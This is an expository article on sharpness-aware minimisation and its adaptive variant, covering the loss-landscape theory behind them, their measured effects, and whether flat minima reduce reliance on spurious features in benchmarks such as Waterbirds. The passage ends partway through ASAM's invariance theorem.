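# Sharpness-aware minimisation, its adaptive variant, and whether flat minima protect against spurious features

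## Spurious features, subpopulation shift and flat minima

A spurious feature is a property of an input that predicts the label in most training examples but has no stable link to the label. For example, a water background predicts the label "duck" in most photographs, but ducks also stand on lawns. Neural networks readily learn such features and then misclassify examples that break the pattern. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards flat minima, where the loss stays low when the network's weights change slightly. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) does the same but measures those changes relative to the size of each weight. Researchers disagree about whether flat minima keep a network from relying on spurious features.

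### Waterbirds and its four groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, one of the standard datasets for studying spurious features. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (two kinds of forest) from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

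A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists their sizes, which add up to the 4,795 training images that Sagawa and colleagues report. The last column below comes from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) and is for a network trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method, which minimises the average loss over all training examples.

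| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

This network's average accuracy is 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 72.6%. The average is so high partly because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. They had split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set so that they could measure the rare groups properly. Without this weighting, the same network would score about 86% on the test images.

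The bird's shape is a core feature, meaning that it predicts the label in every group. A classifier that used only the background would get close to 0% on the two small groups, while one that used only the bird should do about equally well on all four. The ERM network falls in between, so it must be using both.

The training data are a mixture of groups, $P = \sum_g p_g P_g$, where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within it. Under subpopulation shift, the test data follow $\sum_g q_g P_g$ instead, with new shares $q_g$ but the same distribution within each group. Accuracy under any such shift is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. The field reports this lowest value, called worst-group accuracy, for that reason.

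Domain shift differs from subpopulation shift in that the test data come from a source absent in training, such as sketches when the training data were photographs. Accuracy on the training groups therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy on the test data. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. A classifier faces a spurious correlation if most of the dogs it has seen wore collars and most of the cats didn't, whereas it faces a new domain if it has seen only photographs and must now label cartoons. A method can help with one of these problems without helping with the other.

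Three more datasets recur in this literature. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. The spurious feature is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, which occurs in 58% of the toxic training comments and 38% of the others. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", and 76% of the training pairs containing such a word are contradictions.

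These benchmarks have some limitations. The worst group in CelebA has only 180 test images, so a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost four percentage points. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong. The worst group also need not be the smallest. In MultiNLI, the smallest group is entailment pairs with a negation word, but the network of Liu and colleagues does worst on neutral pairs with a negation word.

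### Simplicity bias

A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the Waterbirds training images right. So once a network has learned to use the background, minimising the average loss does little to make it learn anything about birds. This doesn't explain why the network learns the background first.

The usual answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to learn the easiest predictive feature and neglect the others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how extreme this bias can be, using images that stacked a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck. Either half could be used to predict the label, and a network that saw only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy. Shah and colleagues trained four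 standard architectures on 50,000 of the stacked images, and all four reached 100% accuracy.

They then replaced one half of each image with the corresponding half of a randomly drawn image, which broke the link between that half and the label. The networks' scores stayed essentially the same when the photograph was random, but were no longer related to the label when the digit was random. The networks' outputs depended on the digit alone, although the photograph was almost as informative.

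In their synthetic data, Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as the feature allows. The fewer the pieces, the simpler the feature. In one of these datasets, the simplest feature was right only 95% of the time, while each of the more complex ones was always right. The networks still used only the simplest feature and ended at about 95% test accuracy. The same networks reached 100% when that feature was removed from the data, so they were able to learn the complex features.

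Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real spurious features are simple in this sense. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The stacked images also contain no counterexamples, whereas Waterbirds has 240 training images in which background and bird disagree. These counterexamples probably explain why the ERM network on Waterbirds relies only partly on the background.

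Joshi and colleagues argue that networks rely on spurious features because they learn them faster than core ones. They built two versions of a four-class dataset, one with a spurious feature that networks learn very early and one with a spurious feature that they learn later, but still before the core feature. ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 21.9% and 29.3% on the two versions, although its average accuracy was above 95% on both.

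### The standard remedies and the labels they need

Sagawa and colleagues proposed to change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_w \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights, $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and scales each gradient step by the weight of the example's group. It needs a group label for every training example.

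Switching from ERM to group DRO did little by itself, because large networks fit their whole training set, including the rare groups. When the loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has almost nothing left to minimise. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified every training image in its worst Waterbirds group, but only 60.0% of that group's test images. On CelebA, under the usual settings, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%.

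The remedy was to stop the network from fitting every training image. With the penalty on large weights set to ten thousand times its default, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. ERM with the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because a network that cannot fit every image minimises its average loss by fitting the common ones and getting the rare ones wrong. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) also lists the need for strong regularisation as a drawback of group DRO, along with the cost of group labels.

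Liu and colleagues compared the two objectives after tuning both for worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 57.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Last-layer retraining takes less compute. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced it. As LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar describe the procedure, one trains the whole network by ERM, then freezes everything except the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction, and refits that layer on held-out data in which all groups are equally common. The original version takes half the validation set, keeps every example of the smallest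 group and cuts the other groups down to match. On Waterbirds, that leaves about 66 images per group.

The idea rests on the hypothesis that ERM learns the core features but gives the spurious ones too much weight in the final layer. The original results of 91.1% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA, about level with group DRO, support this hypothesis. However, they are hard to reconcile with the stacked-image experiment, where the output did not depend on the photograph at all. Group labels are still necessary, but only for the small set used in refitting.

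Even a few group labels can be hard to get. Someone has to identify the spurious feature before anyone can annotate it, and annotation costs money and may raise privacy problems. Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, trains one network, finds the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second network that gives those examples more weight. It reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with no group labels in the training set. But they had chosen its settings using a validation set with group labels, and worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy instead. SAM and ASAM use no group labels in training, which is a large part of their appeal here if they work.

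These methods are judged by their gains over ERM, but the ERM baseline varies widely. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% in one experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, 6.7% in another that stopped after a single pass through the data, and 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' work. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar got 81.9% by balancing the two classes and adding half the validation set to the training data. Training length can matter as much. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that, with classes balanced by drawing the rarer one more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed as training went on. A five-point gain over another paper's ERM figure is therefore weak evidence that a new method works.

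### The idea of a flat minimum

The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of the network's weights. One can think of it as a surface with a horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as its height. Training moves the weights downhill until they settle near a minimum. How steeply the surface rises around that point is a matter of curvature, and the Hessian, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the loss in the weights, records it. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small change $\delta$ in the weights raises the loss by about

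$$L(w+\delta) - L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a given distance of the current weights, and a minimum with low sharpness is flat. The largest eigenvalue of $H$, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the steepest curvature. A step of length $\rho$ in that direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the loss rises by about 0.5 if $\lambda_{\max}$ is 100 and by about 0.005 if it is 1.

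The idea that flat minima are better goes back to the 1990s. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and gave an algorithm that searches for one. Its argument is based on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and its errors. The weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to write down because they can be specified roughly, whereas a small rounding error at a sharp minimum would ruin the fit.

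Suppose that each weight lies between 0 and 1. If it may be off by a sixteenth, four bits are enough to record it; if it may be off by only a thousandth, it takes about ten. For a network with a million weights that is four million bits against ten million. When two networks fit the training data equally well, the flat one has the shorter description, and by the principle it should overfit less. (The sum depends on the units in which one measures the weights, which is the difficulty that ASAM tries to deal with.)

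Interest revived with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). Networks train on batches of examples, and large batches make it easier to share the work among many machines. The paper reported that large-batch training lowered test accuracy by up to 5%, even for smaller networks, and that the drop came with markedly sharper minima. The proposed explanation, as restated in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), is that a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient, and the noise knocks the weights out of narrow basins and lets them settle in wide ones. A large batch gives a more accurate estimate, with too little noise to have this effect.

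This was a correlation, and batch size affects more than sharpness. Training on the same data in larger batches also means fewer weight updates. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that later experiments traced the gap to the number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number. It also reports that others trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. These results weaken the evidence from large-batch training that flat minima generalise better, but leave open whether they do for some other reason.

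All of this history concerns test data from the same distribution as the training data. According to the description-length argument, flat minima should reduce overfitting, but a network that relies on the background in Waterbirds is not overfitting in the ordinary sense, since the background predicts the label in 95% of the training images. Flat minima may even favour the spurious feature, because the argument links them to simple networks and, if Shah and colleagues are right, the spurious feature is the simple one. A network is simple in the first sense if its weights need few bits of precision, and a feature is simple in the second if its decision boundary has few pieces. These two kinds of simplicity need not go together, but the argument does not rule out that they do.

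A minimum of the average training loss can also look flat even if the loss of a small group is sharp there. The average loss is a weighted sum of the group losses, so its Hessian is $H = \sum_g p_g H_g$. The 56 waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%. If their loss has a curvature of 50 in some direction in which the other three groups have none, the curvature of the average loss in that direction is about 0.6.

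The loss landscape might still distinguish networks that training accuracy cannot. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues with the usual settings, ERM and group DRO both classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, but their worst-group test accuracies were 60.0% and 76.9%, respectively. The shape of the loss around a network's weights can also be measured without knowing the groups. However, flatness is a property of the average training loss, whereas reliance on a spurious feature shows in the loss of small groups, so it is unclear why flatness would indicate that reliance.

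## How sharpness-aware minimisation works and what it does to the loss landscape

Ordinary training minimises the loss at a single point in weight space. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed minimising the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of that point instead:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(w+\delta)$$

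Here $\rho$ is the perturbation radius, which the user chooses. Foret and colleagues suggest a default of 0.05 and keep the usual penalty on large weights. The highest loss nearby is the loss at $w$ plus the sharpness, so it is low only if the model fits the training data well and the surrounding region is flat.

Foret and colleagues motivate this objective with a theorem. With high probability, the loss on new data from the training distribution is at most the highest training loss within distance $\rho$, plus a term that grows with $\|w\|^2/\rho^2$. For networks of realistic size, this bound is too loose to be informative. With 50,000 training images and a million weights, it exceeds an error rate of 100% once the weight vector is longer than about half of $\rho$, and real weight vectors are far longer than that. The theorem also doesn't cover subpopulation shift, because it assumes that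 the new data come from the training distribution. The evidence for SAM is therefore mostly experimental.

### From the objective to the update

Finding the highest loss within distance $\rho$ exactly would be far too slow to do at every training step. Foret and colleagues start by replacing the loss near $w$ with a straight-line approximation, $L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + \delta^\top g$, where $g = \nabla L(w)$ is the gradient. Among all perturbations of length at most $\rho$, the one that raises this approximation most points along the gradient:

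$$\hat\delta = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

Next they need the gradient of $L(w+\hat\delta)$ with respect to $w$. Since $\hat\delta$ itself depends on $w$, the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_w L(w+\hat\delta(w)) = \nabla L(w+\hat\delta) + \left(\frac{\partial \hat\delta}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla L(w+\hat\delta)$$

The term with $\partial\hat\delta/\partial w$ contains the Hessian, and Foret and colleagues drop it to save time. With learning rate $\eta$, which sets the length of each step, the update is then

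$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w_t + \rho\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

SAM takes the gradient at the perturbed weights but applies it to the original ones. Each step computes two gradients, so it takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary step. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary training for twice as many passes through the data and reported the better of its two results.

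For example, the loss $L = \tfrac12(10w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ is a bowl that curves ten times as sharply along $w_1$ as along $w_2$. At $(0.1, 1)$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$, which has length 1.41, so with $\rho = 0.1$ the perturbation is $(0.071, 0.071)$. At the perturbed point $(0.171, 1.071)$ the gradient is $(1.71, 1.07)$. The SAM step is therefore 71% longer than the ordinary one along $w_1$, but only 7% longer along $w_2$. With a learning rate of 0.05, ordinary gradient descent moves to $(0.05, 0.95)$ and SAM to $(0.015, 0.946)$.

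Both approximations are crude, but making them more exact hardly helps. Foret and colleagues tried up to five uphill steps instead of one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes. On CIFAR-10, the estimated sharpness at the end of training was more than ten times as high with five steps as with one, so a single step greatly underestimates how much the loss can rise near a minimum. Yet with five steps, test error stayed at 2.77% on CIFAR-10 and fell only from 16.72% to 16.60% on CIFAR-100.

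Restoring the dropped term increased test error in an experiment on CIFAR-10. The updates with and without the term pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training, then gradually diverged. Foret and colleagues could not explain this result.

### Which sharpness SAM minimises

Expanding the loss at the perturbed weights gives

$$L(w+\hat\delta) \approx L(w) + \rho\,\|g\| + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\frac{g^\top H g}{\|g\|^2}$$

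In the bowl above, the perturbation raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.719. The gradient term $\rho\|g\|$ accounts for 0.141 of this rise and the curvature term for 0.028. SAM therefore mainly penalises the gradient's length while the gradient is large. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so curvature distinguishes one minimum from another.

However, SAM never settles at a minimum. In a bowl, the SAM gradient is $g + \rho Hg/\|g\|$, which multiplies the component along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1 + \rho\lambda/\|g\|$. This factor grows as the gradient shrinks, so SAM overshoots. In the example, it ends up alternating between $w_1 = 0.033$ and $w_1 = -0.033$ while $w_2$ goes to zero, so the gradient points along the steepest direction of the bowl.

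These jumps can't reach a flatter region in a bowl whose curvature is the same everywhere. But large networks usually have many connected minima with different curvatures. A simple model is the valley $L = \tfrac12 a(u)\,v^2$. Every point on its floor, $v = 0$, is a minimum with zero loss, and $a(u)$ is the curvature across the valley at position $u$. Ordinary gradient descent stops when it reaches the floor. SAM takes its gradient about $\rho$ up the valley wall, where the slope along the valley is $\tfrac12\rho^2 a'(u)$. Each step therefore also moves $u$ a little towards lower $a(u)$, where the valley is wider.

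Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove a general version of this. When SAM computes its gradients on the whole training set, it first follows ordinary gradient descent to a minimum. It then moves along the set of minima in the direction that lowers $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. This second phase takes on the order of $1/(\eta\rho^2)$ steps, or about 4,000 for $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.05$. The proof assumes that the minima form a smooth connected surface and that $\eta$ and $\rho$ are very small.

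Wen and colleagues also show that the approximations behind SAM are less innocent than they look. They compare three losses that one might minimise and work out which minima each one favours when $\rho$ is small:

| Loss to minimise | Minima it favours |
|---|---|
| Highest loss within distance $\rho$ | Those with the lowest largest eigenvalue |
| Loss after a step of length $\rho$ along the gradient | Those with the lowest smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
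| Average loss after a random step of length $\rho$ | Those with the lowest trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) |

SAM's derivation replaces the highest loss nearby with the loss after a step along the gradient. Minimising that loss exactly would be a poor way to find flat minima, because it can be low beside a sharp minimum if the gradient points along the flattest of the curved directions. Dropping the Hessian term avoids this problem, because the simplified update turns the gradient towards the most sharply curved direction. This may be why Foret and colleagues got worse results when they restored the term, but they trained on batches, and this part of the theory covers only gradients on the whole training set.

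### Why batch size matters

When training uses batches, SAM perturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss of the current batch. Wen and colleagues prove that with batches of a single example, SAM lowers the trace of the Hessian rather than its largest eigenvalue. They assume a network with one output that fits every example exactly. The Hessian of a single example's loss has only one non-zero eigenvalue in this case, so that eigenvalue equals the trace. Each step lowers this eigenvalue for one example, and the average of these eigenvalues over all examples is the trace of the full Hessian.

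These two goals can conflict. Suppose one minimum has eigenvalues 10 and 1 and another has 8 and 8. SAM on the whole training set favours the second, because its largest eigenvalue is lower. With batches of one, SAM favours the first, because its trace is 11 rather than 16. Wen and colleagues have no result for batch sizes in between. If two batches have different steepest directions, their gradients cannot both line up with their own steepest directions at the same weights.

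The distinction could matter for small groups. In the earlier Waterbirds example, a sharp direction for the waterbirds on land added only about 0.6 to the curvature of the average loss. If the average loss has a curvature of 5 in some other direction, the 0.6 has no effect on $\lambda_{\max}$, but it still adds to the trace. SAM with very small batches would therefore tend to reduce this curvature, but only weakly, because each group's contribution to the trace is still weighted by the group's size.

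In practice, each perturbation can be computed from fewer examples than the batch contains. Foret and colleagues split each batch among several processors, and each processor computed its own perturbation from its share of $m$ examples. Their CIFAR runs used batches of 256 on eight processors, so $m$ was 32. When they varied $m$ for a small network on CIFAR-10, smaller values tended to give lower test error. Sharpness measured on small subsets also predicted the gap between training and test performance better than sharpness measured on the whole training set, even though their theorem concerns the whole training set. The trace result fits this pattern but doesn't cover $m = 32$. Two studies that use the same $\rho$ may therefore be minimising different kinds of sharpness if their batches or hardware differ.

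### The edge of stability

The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the weights converge only if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. When gradient descent trains a network on the whole training set at each step, the largest curvature $\lambda_{\max}$ often rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. Researchers call this value the edge of stability.

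Long and Bartlett (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability*, derive the corresponding value for SAM. Since SAM multiplies the gradient along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1+\rho\lambda/\|g\|$, the condition $\eta\lambda < 2$ becomes $\eta\lambda(1+\rho\lambda/\|g\|) < 2$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the edge:

$$\lambda_{\text{edge}} = \frac{\|g\|}{2\rho}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{8\rho}{\eta\|g\|}} - 1\right)$$

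SAM's edge of stability, the largest curvature at which it remains stable, falls as the gradient shrinks, unlike gradient descent's. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and a perturbation radius of $\rho = 0.1$, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 20. SAM's edge is 10 when the gradient has length 1, 4 when it has length 0.1, and about 1.4 when it has length 0.01. SAM can therefore leave a sharp minimum where gradient descent would stay.

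Long and Bartlett tracked the Hessian's largest eigenvalues during training on handwritten digits, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small language-modelling task. In all three, the largest eigenvalue under SAM stayed close to their formula across much of the range of settings they tried. On the digits, SAM with a radius of only 0.1 gave a Hessian about ten times smaller than gradient descent did, at a similar training loss.

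SAM reached these smooth regions early, while the training loss was still high. In Wen and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, SAM first finds a minimum and then moves slowly along the set of minima. The two results are compatible because their proof assumes very small $\eta$ and $\rho$. Long and Bartlett's experiments are closer to how people use SAM, but they are small, and each setting has only one run.

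*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) examines how the limit depends on which examples cause the curvature. It finds that SAM has a stricter limit than SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on batches). But the limit is more lenient for curvature that all examples share than for curvature that comes from only a few. The paper concludes that SAM amplifies simplicity bias. This would be a problem on Waterbirds, where most training images share the link between background and label.

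However, the analysis simplifies SAM's update because the division by $\|g\|$ is hard to handle. That division may matter, because Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, attribute to it an opposite tendency, in which simple two-layer linear networks trained with SAM rely on weaker features first.

### Measured effects on curvature and test accuracy

SAM lowers curvature in practice. Foret and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without it and estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The largest was about 24 at the end of ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the fifth largest also fell, from as much as 11.4 to 2.6, so the direction of highest curvature stood out less from the rest.

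The original accuracy results made SAM popular. In 2020, it cut the test error of a wide residual network, a standard type of image classifier, from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the error of a 152-layer residual network fell from 20.3% to 18.4%. The gains were smaller for networks that already had strong protection against overfitting. The best network's error on CIFAR-100 fell only from 10.6% to 10.3%.

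Gains in more recent runs are similar in size. In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods, including ASAM and their own variant, LE-SAM. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset and network | SGD | SAM | ASAM | LE-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.31% | 96.52% | 96.53% | 96.60% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.31% | 80.17% | 80.68% | 81.51% |
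| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 81.55% | 83.42% | 83.63% | 84.91% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.02% | 76.70% | 76.68% | 77.41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 77.81% | 78.54% | 78.43% | 79.31% |

SAM beats SGD in every row, by about two points on CIFAR-100 and less than one on ImageNet. ASAM does about as well as SAM. These are average accuracies on test data from the training distribution, so even a reliable gain may not improve accuracy on the worst group.

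SAM's largest gains came from training data with wrong labels. When Foret and colleagues replaced 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, SGD reached 26.2% accuracy on clean test data and SAM reached 77.9%. With 20% noise, the figures were 84.8% and 95.1%. This benefit may not carry over to spurious features. For a network that relies on the background, the few Waterbirds images that break the pattern are much like mislabelled ones. If SAM works by making such exceptions harder to fit, it could reduce accuracy on the groups where accuracy is already lowest.

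It's also unclear whether SAM raises accuracy by lowering curvature. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) studies networks for analogue hardware, which adds random noise to the weights. In one experiment, a network was trained on CIFAR-100 with random weight perturbations. At one noise level, the best choice of perturbation raised accuracy from 56.2% to 71.0%, but the same training lowered noise-free accuracy from 79.3% to 78.0%. The network had become much less sensitive to changes in its weights, which is a form of flatness, so flatness in one sense can increase without improving noise-free accuracy. This doesn't refute the flatness explanation for SAM, because SAM's perturbations follow the gradient and are not random.

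### Problems with a fixed radius

Recent criticism of the perturbation step focuses on its fixed length. Wang and colleagues argue that the gradient term $\rho\|g\|$ is much larger than the curvature term for most of training, so SAM mostly penalises the gradient's length and favours flatness only near the end. On CIFAR-100, they found that using SGD for the first 160 epochs (passes through the training data) and then SAM gave almost the same final accuracy as using SAM throughout. Long and Bartlett found that SAM lowers curvature early in training, but given the CIFAR-100 result, this early flattening may add little to test accuracy.

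LE-SAM keeps the direction of the perturbation but changes its length at every step:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\sigma}{\|g_t\| + c}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed budget for the rise in loss, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A perturbation of this length raises the straight-line approximation of the loss by about $\sigma$, however steep the surface is. Wang and colleagues also cap the radius and shrink the budget to zero over the last epochs, because a tiny gradient would otherwise produce a huge perturbation. In their tests on CIFAR-100, the largest eigenvalue and the trace were both lower with LE-SAM than with SAM. Using LE-SAM for the whole run also worked clearly better than switching it on late.

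Wang and colleagues' explanation for these results is less convincing. They say the gradient term becomes the constant $\sigma$ and so drops out under differentiation, leaving only curvature. But the LE-SAM gradient is approximately $g + \sigma Hg/\|g\|^2$, and $Hg/\|g\|^2$ is the derivative of $\log\|g\|$. To this order, SAM descends $L + \rho\|g\|$ and LE-SAM descends $L + \sigma\log\|g\|$. LE-SAM therefore still penalises the gradient's length, but less than SAM does when the gradient is large and more when it is small. Its better accuracy may come from this change in when the penalty is strongest. The comparison also rests on their own runs, with three random seeds per method.

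Jacobson and colleagues found a different problem with large radii. Because the loss landscape is uneven, the gradient at the perturbed weights can nearly vanish, and training then makes little progress. They got better results by starting with a small perturbation and increasing it gradually. In Wang and colleagues' run on CIFAR-100, by contrast, LE-SAM's radius started large, shrank as the gradients grew and rose again late in training.

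## How the adaptive variant corrects for the scale of the weights

Even if the radius changes during training, it is still a distance in weight space, and the same distance can be large for one network and small for another. Two networks can make identical predictions even though one has weights a hundred times as large in some layer. SAM's measure of sharpness then differs between them, and ASAM changes the measure to remove this difference.

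### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised the objection that led to ASAM. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the input of a ReLU therefore doubles its output. For the same reason, one can multiply all the weights of one layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and divide those of the next layer by $\alpha$ without changing the network's output for any input, or its accuracy on any group.

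The smallest example has two weights. Take the model $f(x) = abx$ and train it on one example, $x = 1$ with label 1, so that the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every point with $ab = 1$ is a minimum with zero loss, and all these points give the same function, $f(x) = x$. The Hessian there is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are $a^2 + b^2$ and 0. At $(1, 1)$ the largest eigenvalue is 2, and at $(10, 0.1)$ it is 100.01. With a radius of 0.05, the sharpness is about 0.0025 at $(1, 1)$ and 0.125 at $(10, 0.1)$.

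The same thing happens in real networks. Dinh and colleagues show that multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and the next layer's by $1/\alpha$ divides the Hessian's entries for the first layer by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies those for the second by $\alpha^2$. They prove that any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless its Hessian is zero, has equivalent minima whose largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can often make many eigenvalues large at once. It can also raise the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. If the first layer is shrunk until its norm equals that distance, a perturbation within the limit can set the whole layer to zero, and the network then gives the same output for every input.

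Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original measure, the size of the connected region where the error stays roughly constant, fails in the opposite way, because under it all minima of such a network are equally flat. Dinh and colleagues prove that this region has infinite volume at every minimum, since it extends without limit along the set of equivalent networks.

The proofs show which minima exist, but not which ones training finds. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among minima found in practice, flatter ones tend to generalise better. The usual penalty on large weights also gives some protection against lopsided weights. In the two-weight example, it favours $(1,1)$ over $(10, 0.1)$ because the largest eigenvalue, $a^2+b^2$, is also the squared length of the weight vector. But sharpness alone can't be what makes a network generalise well or badly, because someone could make a Waterbirds network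 as sharp as they liked without changing its predictions, whether or not it relies on the background.

### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, keep the idea of a worst perturbation but measure its size relative to the weights. They define adaptive sharpness as

$$\max_{\|T_w^{-1}\delta\| \le \rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w)$$

where $T_w$ is a matrix that depends on the current weights. They call its inverse the normalisation operator. In the element-wise version, $T_w$ is diagonal and its entries are the absolute values $|w_1|, |w_2|, \dots$ of the weights. The constraint then limits the relative changes $\delta_i/w_i$, so a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. SAM's permitted region is a ball, whereas ASAM's is an ellipsoid stretched along the large weights.

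The filter-wise version is for convolutional networks, which slide small blocks of weights called filters over an image. Every weight in a filter has the filter's length as its entry in $T_w$, and weights outside filters still have their own absolute values. A small weight in a large filter may therefore move much further than under the element-wise version. The two versions gave similar test accuracy, and Kwon and colleagues used the element-wise one for their main results.

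In the two-weight example, write the perturbed weights as $a(1+u)$ and $b(1+v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are the relative changes. At a minimum $ab = 1$, so the loss after the perturbation is

$$\tfrac12\big((1+u)(1+v) - 1\big)^2 = \tfrac12(u+v+uv)^2$$

The constraint is $u^2+v^2 \le \rho^2$, and the loss is highest at $u = v = \rho/\sqrt2$, so adaptive sharpness is $\rho^2$ to second order. Neither this value nor the higher-order terms depend on $a$ or $b$, so adaptive sharpness is the same at every point on the curve $ab=1$, including $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$.

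Kwon and colleagues prove this in general. Let $A$ be an invertible matrix that rescales the weights and never changes the loss, so that $L(Aw) = L(w)$ for all $w$. If $T$ satisfies

$$T_{Aw}^{-1}A = T_w^{-1}$$

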